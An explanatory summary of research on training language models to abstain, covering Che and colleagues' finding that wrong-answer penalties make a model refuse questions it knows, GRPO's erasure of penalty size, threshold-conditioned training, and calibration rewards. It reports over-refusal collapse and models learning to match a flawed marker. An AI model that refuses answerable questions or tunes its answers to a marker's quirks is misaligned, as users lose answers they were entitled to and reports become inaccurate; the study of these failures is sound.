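Che and colleagues show that training with a penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain on questions it can answer. In theory, the model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below the threshold set by the penalty.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, with a penalty large enough that answering everything would lose points on average. They then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 other questions that it knew well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

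The hard questions caused the collapse. When they no longer affected the reward signal, the model kept answering the easy ones. The collapse probably happened because a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so each penalty for a wrong answer to a hard question also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it almost never answers, training has hardly any right answers to reinforce. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model does not help either, because its effect weakens at the same rate as that reinforcement.

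The average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, so the reward curve does not reveal the collapse. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten updates and recovered after more than 6,000, but Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

They designed the mixture to make collapse possible, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. But others have seen collapse in practice. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often led models to abstain on every question.

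*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) presents a training method meant to prevent guessing in models that search for information. The reward for abstaining is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success on the question, so answering has the higher expected reward when that chance is above 50%. The method also changes the reward during training if the model starts to collapse.

Another problem is that GRPO's rescaling can erase the size of the penalty. If one rollout in a group gives a wrong answer and the others all abstain, its advantage is the same whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A lone right answer would get an advantage of the same size but opposite sign. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, GRPO encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever threshold the developer intended.

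This may be why an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different thresholds failed. The model's rate of false answers hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. He and colleagues reproduced the failure and found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so GRPO's division removed the effect of the threshold. They dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on.

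Their 4-billion-parameter model then abstained more often as the threshold rose, from about 19% of questions at a 10% threshold to about 49% at a 90% threshold. Its accuracy on the questions it answered improved from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

The method worked worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger model got 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 37 points below the threshold. The thresholds averaged 45%, so it got only about 9% of those questions right. The model had learned to answer less often, but not to tell which facts it knew.

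A model that states its confidence avoids the collapse because it always answers, and a separate rule discards answers whose confidence is below the threshold. He and colleagues compared the two approaches by averaging scores over ten thresholds, from 0% to 90%. At each threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer scored −t and a blank scored 0.

| Training | Average score, 4 billion parameters | Average score, 30 billion parameters |
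|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Correctness and Brier score, with a separate rule | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 0.214 | 0.261 |

Both approaches beat the binary reward, but neither was better at both sizes.

### Who sets the threshold?

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It was 90% in the earlier bookkeeping example, but someone looking for story ideas might accept 10%. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can reflect the harm errors would do in every use, but argue that an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it.

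When a model states its confidence, the user can make this decision, but the Brier reward still has a value judgement built in. He and colleagues prove that the reward for correctness and confidence is twice the score in the table above, averaged over every threshold from 0% to 100%. For example, a right answer at 70% confidence earns 0.91. The model would answer at every threshold up to 70%, for an average score of 0.455, which is half the reward. Weighting all thresholds equally makes the difference between 10% and 20% confidence as important as the difference between 89% and 99%, though a hospital would probably care more about the second.

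### Confidence in what?

All these methods still treat an answer as either right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a biography with several false statements should count as worse than one with a single error.

Faults in the marking also distort the confidence a model states, because the model learns to estimate the chance that the marker will accept its answer. One of Damani and colleagues' questions asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". Their model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Exact match gives that answer 0, so the model would have earned a higher reward by stating less confidence. If a marker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, a model that is right half the time will learn to state 55%.

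Letting the correctness score c take values between 0 and 1 would give credit for nearly right answers, but it would also change which answers training favours. With the Brier score included, a model that states its expected score honestly has an expected reward equal to that score minus the variance of c. An answer certain to earn half marks would then have an expected reward of 0.5, while one with an even chance of full marks or nothing would have 0.25. Under partial credit alone, both would have an expected reward of 0.5, so adding the Brier score would push the model towards safe, partly right answers.
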